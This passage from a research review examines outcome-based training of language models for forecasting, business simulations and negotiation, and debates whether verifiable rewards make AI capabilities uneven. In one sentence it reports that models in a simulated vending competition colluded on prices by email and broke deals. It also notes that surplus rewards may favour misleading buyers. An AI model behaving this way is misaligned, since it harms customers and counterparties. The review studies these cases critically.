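Luck can still push the update in the wrong direction. All eight attempts at a question share the same outcome, so whenever the 70% event happens, the overconfident answer scores higher. In the other 30% of cases it scores lower by a much larger margin, which offsets those gains. Standard GRPO weakens this offset by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. In a group of two attempts, one answering 0.7 and the other 0.9, the advantages would be +1 and −1 whatever happened, and the overconfident answer would receive the +1 70% of the time.

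The trained model became better calibrated. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 new questions, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model. The test was hard because Afifi and colleagues had removed questions that the betting market priced as nearly settled and hidden the market price from the models. Still, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than both models, so the win over Claude is little evidence of foresight. The market scored about 0.19.

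The earlier *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones, and reached a Brier score of 0.190 on a different test. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generated questions automatically from daily news, which greatly extends the supply. Its 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger ones.

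A single undated web page can leak the answer to a past forecasting question. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that rewards based on known outcomes may teach a model to write reasons that fit the outcome instead of the evidence available at the time.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids leaks by using questions about the next day. The system stores each attempt, looks up the outcome the following evening, and then updates the model. Three small models generally improved over eight days of this training. But the system discarded about 36% of the questions because no outcome was available by the following evening. The models therefore practiced on questions such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, and never on a choice whose results take a year to appear. They could also visit betting sites, so they may partly have learned to look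 up the odds.

Models have become very good at forecasting overall. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system combines several models with an elaborate search process, so its score doesn't show how much training models on how events turned out contributed.

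The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures AI systems against human performance at a single past moment. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells the work of superforecasters, but the institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, in a separate series of direct contests, professionals beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Those contests are too old to show how the systems of late 2026 compare with professionals.

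Even excellent forecasting is only part of what strategy requires. A manager wants to know whether sales will rise if the company cuts its prices, but can find out only if the company cuts them. The manager also has to think of the options.

### Simulated businesses and negotiations

A simulation can compress a year of business into a few hours and run it as often as needed. In Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), *Business Arena*, a model runs an online wholesale shop, with products and supplier prices taken from Alibaba's website. In Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), *CEO-Bench*, it runs a software start-up for 500 simulated days. The table gives results for models from the first half of 2026 and later that summer:

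| | Starting money | Best model | Best fixed strategy | What the simulation leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Arena | $80,000 | $188,488 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, average of ten runs) | $436,195 | Real storefronts and inboxes, and all other kinds of business |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best of three runs) | $15.8 million | What the product is: its quality is a number, and customers follow formulas |

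The fixed strategies are ordinary programs that people designed. For CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues tried many settings of a simple set of rules and reported the best, while each model had three runs. The comparison therefore understates how well the models did under uncertainty. But the models were also unreliable, and 51% of all runs in Business Arena lost money. One outcome is also weak evidence about a strategy, since GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best CEO-Bench run and went bankrupt in the other two.

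Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simpler simulation, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. A strong human strategy would earn an estimated $63,000. In a version where models compete, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition lowers profits, so the two amounts are not directly comparable. The models also coordinated their prices by email, which is illegal in many real markets. A reward based only on the final balance would reinforce such behavior whenever it raised that balance.

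Simulations can show what would have happened if a different option had been chosen. Business Arena can save the whole state of the shop and restart from the same day, so a trainer could compare several choices made in identical circumstances, as GRPO requires. It can also trace each gain or loss to particular decisions. Pan and colleagues propose using these features for reinforcement learning, but so far they have used the simulation only for testing.

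But long simulations are expensive. Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 at public prices. At that rate, matching the number of attempts in Afifi and colleagues' forecasting run would cost about $4.5 million, compared with less than $200 for forecasts from the small Qwen model.

A simulated market also reflects its designers' assumptions about how markets behave. If they overestimate how much customers respond to advertising, the trained model will advertise too much. Pan and colleagues checked for crude shortcuts by comparing sensible strategies with careless ones, and the sensible ones earned more in all five areas they tested. That makes the simulation a better test, but only testing in real businesses could show whether skill in the simulation transfers to them.

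Researchers have already trained models to negotiate using simulated results. The reward is typically the surplus, so a seller who would accept $60 and gets $85 earns $25. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way obtained more than twice the surplus of leading general models. *Learning to Sell* (2026) extends the method to one seller with several products and several buyers, and its 30-billion-parameter model matched or beat much larger ones.

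These are some of the clearest gains from training on a strategic task, and they carried over to new kinds of simulated opponents. But the surplus from a single round of bargaining measures only part of what makes a deal good. The reward counts only today's price, while a seller who misleads a buyer may earn more today but lose the buyer's business next year.

### Progress that pass-or-fail tests miss

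Models' research judgment may also be improving without people noticing. If a model's ideas for experiments aren't good enough to use, a researcher who tries each new version will keep rejecting them, even if the ideas improve with each version.

The research-reproduction task mentioned earlier illustrates this. Models from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 had to rebuild a 2018 experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows, revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but scores on a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. Some of the later failures were narrow, such as those in which a missing minus sign made the two programs cooperate instead of compete.

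Forecasting is a larger example, because its scores are continuous. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that the best Brier score among AI models had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year. The institute projected from that trend that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Several systems roughly matched them by July. A test that measured only whether AI had caught up would have shown no progress until then.

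This argument works best where someone can already recognize success. Whoever wrote the 14 requirements knew what a correct reproduction looked like, and every forecasting question eventually has an answer. Nobody can write an equivalent list in advance for a company deciding what to build next or a laboratory choosing its next research program. Partial scores for such choices have to come from judges, such as the Claude model that compared next steps or the experts who rated research plans, so a rising score may mean that the decisions are better or only that they are more persuasive.

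## The argument that verifiable training makes capabilities uneven

No program can grade a research agenda or a business strategy the way it grades a proof or a bug fix. Many people expect this difference to give models a spiky capability profile, with very strong abilities in some areas and much weaker ones in others. Their argument has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning improves the abilities it can grade.
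2. Most gradable tasks come from a few domains.
3. The gains carry over only partly to other tasks.
4. Substitutes for a verifier, such as rubrics and judge models, work less well.

The argument also assumes that graded training accounts for a large share of models' progress. If pretraining improved every ability quickly, the uneven gains from graded training in the last stage would be barely noticeable.

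### Wei, Karpathy and Ord

Wei's version, which he calls "verifier's law", is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the task's verifiability, and that AI will solve everything that is both solvable and easy to verify. His main reason is that fast, reliable checks allow many training updates, each with a lot of signal. He therefore expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence. Some verifiable problems don't require a general skill. For example, AlphaEvolve can focus entirely on a single hexagon problem, because an unsolved problem only has to be solved once.

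Andrej Karpathy draws a similar conclusion from his rule that trained models automate what people can verify. He expects models to improve rapidly in mathematics and code, possibly surpassing the best experts, and more slowly in creative and strategic work.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Oxford University researcher Toby Ord estimates how much information a model can learn per token of training. Models choose each token from 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so the next token of a text carries at most about 16 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can already guess most of the text, the next token carries about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, and the model must write a whole attempt to get it. If an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the grade provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than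 the next token does late in pretraining. For agents that write a million tokens per attempt, it provides three million times less.

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information per attempt, reached when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, a grade carries only 0.08 bits on average, because the model nearly always fails and the grade is usually easy to predict.

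Ord infers that reinforcement learning can take a narrow skill very far but adds little breadth. Pretraining taught models about thousands of topics that their developers never had in mind, such as fashion and Ming dynasty politics. By contrast, training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Those systems had no pretraining, so they are weak evidence of how language models behave. Ord also concedes that some bits of information are more valuable than others, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

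Wei and Ord therefore disagree about how much a model learns from a graded attempt, though both expect uneven results. Ord's calculation also applies to rubric scores, which contain only a few bits of information each. The calculation helps explain why reinforcement learning produces narrow gains, but not why those gains came in mathematics and code. Ord attributes that to AI companies choosing to do the extra training on those topics.

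### Is verifier's law circular?

Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment, which makes it almost trivially true that developers can train models on verifiable tasks. Wei's law is also hard to refute. For example, if models trained with rubrics learn to plan research, a defender can say that research planning was verifiable all along.

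The law applies only to solvable tasks, which gives its defenders another way to dismiss counterexamples. For instance, a computer can check almost instantly whether a text produces a given cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a text for a modern hash function. A defender of the law can simply classify this task as unsolvable.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four of his five properties, and that benchmarks without them would struggle to become popular. This leaves no comparison group, so the benchmark results show that AI solves verifiable tasks but not that it solves other tasks more slowly.

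Someone could test the law by rating the tasks before training and then devoting the same resources to each. The RL Feasibility Index described earlier is a start, although tasks could also earn credit on it for rubrics and judge models.

The claim of proportionality is doubtful if taken literally. In the blind tests described earlier, cheap imitation training was enough to make expert readers prefer ChatGPT's short passages to those of trained writers, so the model improved easily at a task with no good verifier. The law would be more defensible if it applied only to reinforcement learning, or to abilities for which developers have no good examples to imitate.

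### Data, money and attention

Training data is another explanation for the same pattern. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models become good at whatever they get to practice, and that the internet lets them practice very few kinds of work. Public code is a record of the work itself, but for most other jobs the internet offers only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and gives closing a funding round as an example of work that has no equivalent of GitHub.

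Commercial value and the attention of AI companies could also make capabilities uneven. Coding is valuable, and AI companies use models for it themselves. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, describes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) a supply chain of firms that build environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Reed cites an account by one of these firms, Mechanize, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects one observed failure. If models gain skills one at a time like this, their strengths depend heavily on which environments their developers decided to buy. Karpathy's later account also treats developers' choices as a cause, alongside verifiability.

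Fixing bugs cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict that models will be good at it. Other tasks can:

| Task | Can a program grade it? | Is the work itself public text? | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Mostly | Yes | High |
| Playing the board game Dominion | Yes, the rules decide who wins | Very little | Low |
| Writing a novel | No | Yes | Modest |
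| Closing a funding round | Only the result, months later | No | High |

Reed reports that Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for the game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. This is a casual observation, but it suggests that a perfect verifier does little good until somebody uses it for training. Novels are evidence that data coverage doesn't fully explain uneven capabilities, since models have been trained on many complete novels and writing a good one is still a standard example of a task that is hard for them.

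The explanations also overlap, because verifiable tasks attract more attention from researchers. Reed quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang as saying that researchers want an important problem with a clear evaluation, and then "they just wanna optimise it." If companies invest where they can measure progress, verifiability is a cause of the gap, but more money and patience could still narrow it.

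### Carry-over and substitutes

Evidence is mixed on whether gains from training carry over to other tasks. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics questions alone produced most of the gain on a test of 14 subjects, though part of that may reflect practice in answering exam questions. Harvey's training on tasks with client files left scores on hard open-ended legal questions almost unchanged.

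Ord's distinction between intelligence and capability could reconcile such results. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), he replies to Reed that training in a data center might produce something like a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but could not yet run Apple. Acquiring the missing experience could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. On this view, general reasoning transfers well, but knowledge of a particular company or profession does not.

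Substitutes for verifiers work less well but are still useful. In the Scale AI study, rubric training made medical answers longer and less accurate, even with a strong judge. At Meta, it produced research plans that experts usually preferred to the untrained model's. The argument for uneven capabilities depends on substitutes staying weaker, and most of the evidence so far comes from small models and one or two years of work.

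### Checking during training and checking at work

In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt refined the argument in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). He points out that when work is easy to check, developers can use the checks as a reward for training, and the finished model can use them to find and correct its own mistakes as it works. For example, a model can write a test suite for a large program and then spend days improving the program against it. A bad early decision does little harm if a failing test soon reveals it.

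Greenblatt divides tasks into three groups:

| Task | Help in training | Help while the model works | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can check its own results cheaply | Yes | Yes | Rebuilding a known program, proving a theorem in Lean |
| Only the trainer can check easily | Yes | No | Exam questions with a hidden answer key |
| Checking is hard for everyone | Little | Little | Choosing a research program |

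(The examples are not Greenblatt's.) Greenblatt thinks the gap between the top two rows is much larger than the gap between the bottom two. The attempts to extend RLVR described in earlier sections use reference answers in fields such as medicine or economics to give the trainer a reward, but a doctor's real patient has no reference answer. If Greenblatt is right, such training should help much less than a check the model can run itself.

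His main evidence is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. For software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, he estimated that the horizon of public models was between a month and several years as of March 2026. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's standard set of tasks, while he had expected it to be four times. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was a third to a half as long as on METR's set. If METR's tasks roughly represent the middle row and company tasks the bottom row, these ratios fit his ranking of the gaps.

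The comparison is informal, and the task sets also differ in how far a model can progress by small steps. Greenblatt's estimates come partly from his own trials. In two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, his system completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was poor at finding and choosing ideas. But that task involved improving something people had already optimized, which would be difficult for anyone. His estimates are also for a 50% success rate. At 90%, he expected horizons of only hours or days, even on the easily checked tasks.

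Greenblatt also roughly estimates how much graded training contributes to progress. He thinks taste and judgment come mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and that they transfer poorly between domains. He estimates that progress from pretraining is two to three times slower than overall AI progress. At that rate, an ability that improves only through pretraining would gain four to six months' worth of overall progress each year and fall another six to eight months behind. He adds that pretraining might speed up in 2026, which would narrow the gap.

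### Do all abilities follow the same curve?

In June 2026, Anthropic was more optimistic, writing that every capability it could measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, had so far followed the same curve. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic staff gave it reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many employees thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was now about equal. Anthropic suggested that research taste might be another skill that models fail at for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

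Ord, by contrast, argued in the Oxford AI Governance Initiative essay that models learning from human text improve easily at first but should slow down near the top of the human range, where they run out of better techniques to copy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and game-playing systems passed the best humans without slowing down. Abilities that nobody can grade should therefore level off lower than mathematics and coding.

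The interview summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) gives the example of an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn by trial and error how to run a profitable one. It adds that little theory explains how a system could become superhuman at such skills.

Anthropic's evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, because its "squishier" measures all come from software and AI research, where developers concentrate their training. Open-ended tasks can also have checkable results. In Anthropic's example, Claude had to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Nobody told it how, but it could test one setting at a time and see whether the crashes stopped. Under Greenblatt's scheme, this is one of the easiest kinds of task. The success rate is also based on a Claude model's judgments, and the mix of tasks changed over time.

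The measures also use different scales. When Anthropic asked models to speed up a piece of training code, the average speedup rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold in a year. In its test of research decisions, the share of cases in which the model's choice beat a researcher's rose by 13 percentage points in five months. Both numbers rose, but they don't show whether judgment is keeping pace.

Early growth also reveals little about where a curve will end. Suppose two abilities both start at 1 and at first nearly double every six months, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 50. If both follow the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, they develop like this:

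| | Start | 1.5 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100 | 1 | 7.5 | 39 | 91 |
| Ceiling of 50 | 1 | 7.0 | 28 | 48 |

After a year and a half, they were still indistinguishable in noisy measurements. Anthropic acknowledges that its trends may turn out to be S-curves, and that more data and computing may not produce a great researcher's judgment. It considers a stall unlikely because it has not seen the curve bend.

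### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a related idea to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost for people to verify the result, which depends on scarce human time. The difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify is the "measurability gap". Their model divides work into four zones:

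| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Suppose a lawyer charges $9,000 to review a company's contracts before a merger. An AI agent does the review for $5, but a lawyer needs $6,000 worth of time to check it. The total falls by a third, to $6,005, and making the agent free would save only another $5. The client could pay just $5 by skipping the check, and Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do that. They warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. Automating junior work could also leave fewer people with the experience to check AI's work.

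Checking finished work can be hard even when grading a model during training is easy. A trainer can plant ten errors in a contract and count how many the model finds, but nobody knows how many errors a real client's contract contains.

The runaway risk zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify, is hard to reconcile with the strict form of verifier's law. If AI could learn only what people can verify, few such tasks would exist, yet Catalini and colleagues expect them to multiply. Their prediction could be right if skills carry over from gradable tasks, or if trainers can build checks that users don't have. Their theory also implies that the supply of gradable tasks will grow, since AI turns unstructured activity into data that people can measure. These predictions come from an economic model, and measurements would be needed to show how large each zone is.

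### What measurements could decide

Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord, counts the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The explanations make different predictions about it:

| Measurement | Verifiability is the main cause | Data and attention are the main causes | General ability drives most progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending on a gradable and an ungradable task | The gradable task improves much more | Similar gains if the data are equally good | Similar gains, and other tasks improve too |
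| Tasks that no developer trained on | Little progress between model generations | Little progress, except where new data happen to cover them | Progress at nearly the usual rate |
| Ungradable abilities near expert level | They level off | They keep rising where companies invest | They pass expert level a little later than the others |
| A gradable task with little data and no commercial value | Rapid gains once training starts | Slow gains until someone also supplies data and money | Already fairly good without special training |

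Experts would have to score the tasks that can't be graded automatically through blind comparisons, since using a judge model would assume part of what the experiment is meant to test. Greenblatt's refinement allows a simpler experiment, in which the same model attempts the same software projects with and without the ability to run tests. Training would be identical in both cases, so any difference in the results would come from checking during the work.

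## How uneven capabilities are in measurements

Mathematical proofs and sales pitches can't be scored on a common scale, so researchers usually measure unevenness by comparing a model with people at each task. A model has a smooth profile if it is above or below people by the same amount at every task. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would therefore count as smooth, even though people's own abilities are uneven.

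### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn this definition into a number, the jaggedness index:

1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person.
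2. Limit each z-score to a range such as −3 to +3, so that one vastly superhuman ability doesn't swamp the others.
3. Take the standard deviation of the limited z-scores.

For N tasks with limited z-scores zᵢ and mean z̄, the index is

J = √[Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ÷ N]

It is 0 for a smooth profile and can reach 3 with these limits. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests, the AIME mathematics contest and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles:

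| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, so Gemini 2.5 Pro gets (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics, which made its profile smoother.

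Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method. Two tasks are weak evidence, and a different pair might have shown the opposite trend. The human baselines also differ, since the mathematics scores come from strong contest entrants and the puzzle scores do not come from experts. Both tests have a maximum score. A model that reached it on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, so the index will tend to fall as models approach perfect scores, whatever happens to abilities the tests don't cover.

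Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may make models' capabilities more uneven, but they did not measure this. A program can grade both tests in their example, so the example couldn't show the effect.

### What o1 gained in each subject

The first evidence that reasoning training has uneven effects came in September 2024, from OpenAI's blind comparison of o1-preview with the older GPT-4o. Human raters much preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news summary, reports that they preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing".

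OpenAI also published test scores by subject. The last column of the table is calculated from them:

| Share correct at the first attempt | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | GPT-4o's errors that o1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 20% |

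The three science rows come from the same multiple-choice test, so a program can grade them equally easily, yet the gain was far larger in physics than in biology. Verifiability alone therefore doesn't predict which subjects benefit. A likely reason for the gap is that long calculations help more on physics questions, while biology questions depend more on recall. The biology scores are rough, however, because they appear to come from only 19 questions.

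Longer records show a similar split. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of progress. Three, all concentrated on programming and mathematics, sped up when reasoning models arrived, and these models then improved about two to three times as fast as others. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although a program also grades its machine-learning tasks. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained for such conditions. If so, WeirdML resembles the game Dominion, which is also gradable but neglected in training. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speedup would have been hard to detect.

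Later models closed some of the early gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles on which Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed the average person. Writing improved less steadily, as Altman's admission about GPT-5.2 showed.

### Time horizons by domain

Greenblatt's estimates of time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, covered only software and AI research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for a wider range of work from nine existing benchmarks:

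| Domain | Time horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop software | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

Progress was exponential or faster in every domain METR looked at, but capability levels were very uneven. METR cites inaccurate mouse clicks as a cause of the gap in computer use. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined on their computer-use benchmark to such clicks. A missing verifier can't explain the gap, because programs can check whether an agent has changed a setting or filled in a form.

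This gap has since narrowed a great deal. People completed about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. As described earlier, developers were also buying replicas of office software to train on. This fits the idea that models improve quickly at gradable tasks once developers invest in them, though it doesn't prove that the replicas caused the improvement.

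METR's main series covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its estimates have become less precise as models have improved. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is graded as a whole instead of by an automatic check. METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

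### Office work rated by experienced workers

Finding out whether open-ended work lags requires grading a lot of it by hand. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech did this on the largest scale in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from the job tasks in the O*NET database and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They turned more than 6,000 of these into concrete assignments and tested 41 models. People with experience of the work gave over 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits.

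Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers reached that level. The table shows some of the 22 job families:

| Job family | Accepted without edits | Average length of task |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
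| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

(The 69% for repair doesn't mean that models can mend a boiler. The study left out purely physical work, so the tasks are ones with a substantial written part.)

Computer and mathematical work scores level with business and finance, and only three of the 22 families score lower. It would be near the top if verifiability decided how well models do. Legal work comes last, as predicted, but its score is based on 600 ratings and has a margin of error of at least four points.

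Computing tasks are longer, which explains part of the 13-point gap between computing and repair. Success falls by about 6.6 points when a task takes ten times as long, so the difference in length would account for roughly 4 of those points. The study's format also removed a major advantage that models have in programming, the ability to run their code and correct it, which Greenblatt thinks helps most. Every assignment had to be self-contained, with an answer of at most 700 words, and couldn't depend on opening files or using software.

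Raters in each field also applied their own standards. A management plan may look acceptable to a reader and still fail in practice, and nobody carried out the plans. So similar percentages in management and computing don't show that models are equally good at both.

Trends within a field avoid some of these problems, because the format and standards stay the same. Newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across the job families, with a few exceptions. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The first reasoning models appeared during this period. If their training had helped only with gradable work, success rates should have risen faster in computing than in other fields. However, the data don't include models from 2026 or long projects in which an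 agent uses tools.

### Professional work compared with an expert's

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark lets models use tools and produce whole documents. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe in *GDPval* how professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations and take an expert about seven hours each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

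In the first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. A later *GDPval* poster put the top model at roughly 74%, and OpenAI reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These numbers include ties, and two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, but the rise is too large to be noise. Most of these tasks have no automatic check, so models can improve quickly at work that a program can't fully grade.

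The breakdown by occupation comes from the first round, where results varied widely. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that experts usually judged GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 better than people at software development. The models seemed weaker in occupations that depend on building relationships slowly, working out what a client really wants, or making judgments that go beyond the data. This pattern fits the predictions better than the MIT results do, possibly because software developers in GDPval could receive a finished product.

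Other results suggest that missing information matters as much as missing verifiers. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to find the context it needed. The most common reason for preferring the human's work was that a model hadn't fully followed the instructions, for instance by leaving out a requested section. A checker can often detect such mistakes, so they don't fit the idea that models fail mainly where nobody can grade their work.

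No equally recent figures exist for the newest models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials, so they included a near-perfect mathematics score but no comparable score for professional work.

### Does one general ability explain the scores?

Models that do well on benchmarks in one domain, such as mathematics, tend to do well in others too, which might not happen if graded training produced only narrow skills. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

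Factor analysis and related methods estimate a few hidden scores that account for many test results, much as IQ summarizes a person's results on different puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. The share was 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which covered 19 models on five benchmarks, and about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a different set of results.

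But a strong general factor is compatible with very uneven progress. Suppose each new model scores 10 points higher than the last in coding and 1 point higher in fiction. The two scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the variation, even though coding is improving ten times as fast. The methods used to find a general factor usually put every test on the same scale first, which removes the difference in speed. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, so comparing models released over many years makes the general factor look stronger.

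Some analyses do find specialization. Krakauer's first factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for the reasoning-model period. This drop is consistent with the new training making models more uneven, but the 64% figure comes from just four models, so it is very weak evidence.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used much more data, from over 4,000 open models on a public leaderboard. Of the six possible structures they compared, a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted held-out answers. They also found that gains from model size on one benchmark can coincide with worse performance on another.

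Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for a general factor. In a "deep" world, unrelated tasks depend on one underlying ability, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look almost the same in both worlds.

The "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's title is a weaker second component. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all Claude models. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, May 2026) still found that pattern, though the mathematics gap was within one point for the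 two latest models. Programs can grade both software engineering and mathematics, so a developer's priorities explain this unevenness better than verifiability does.

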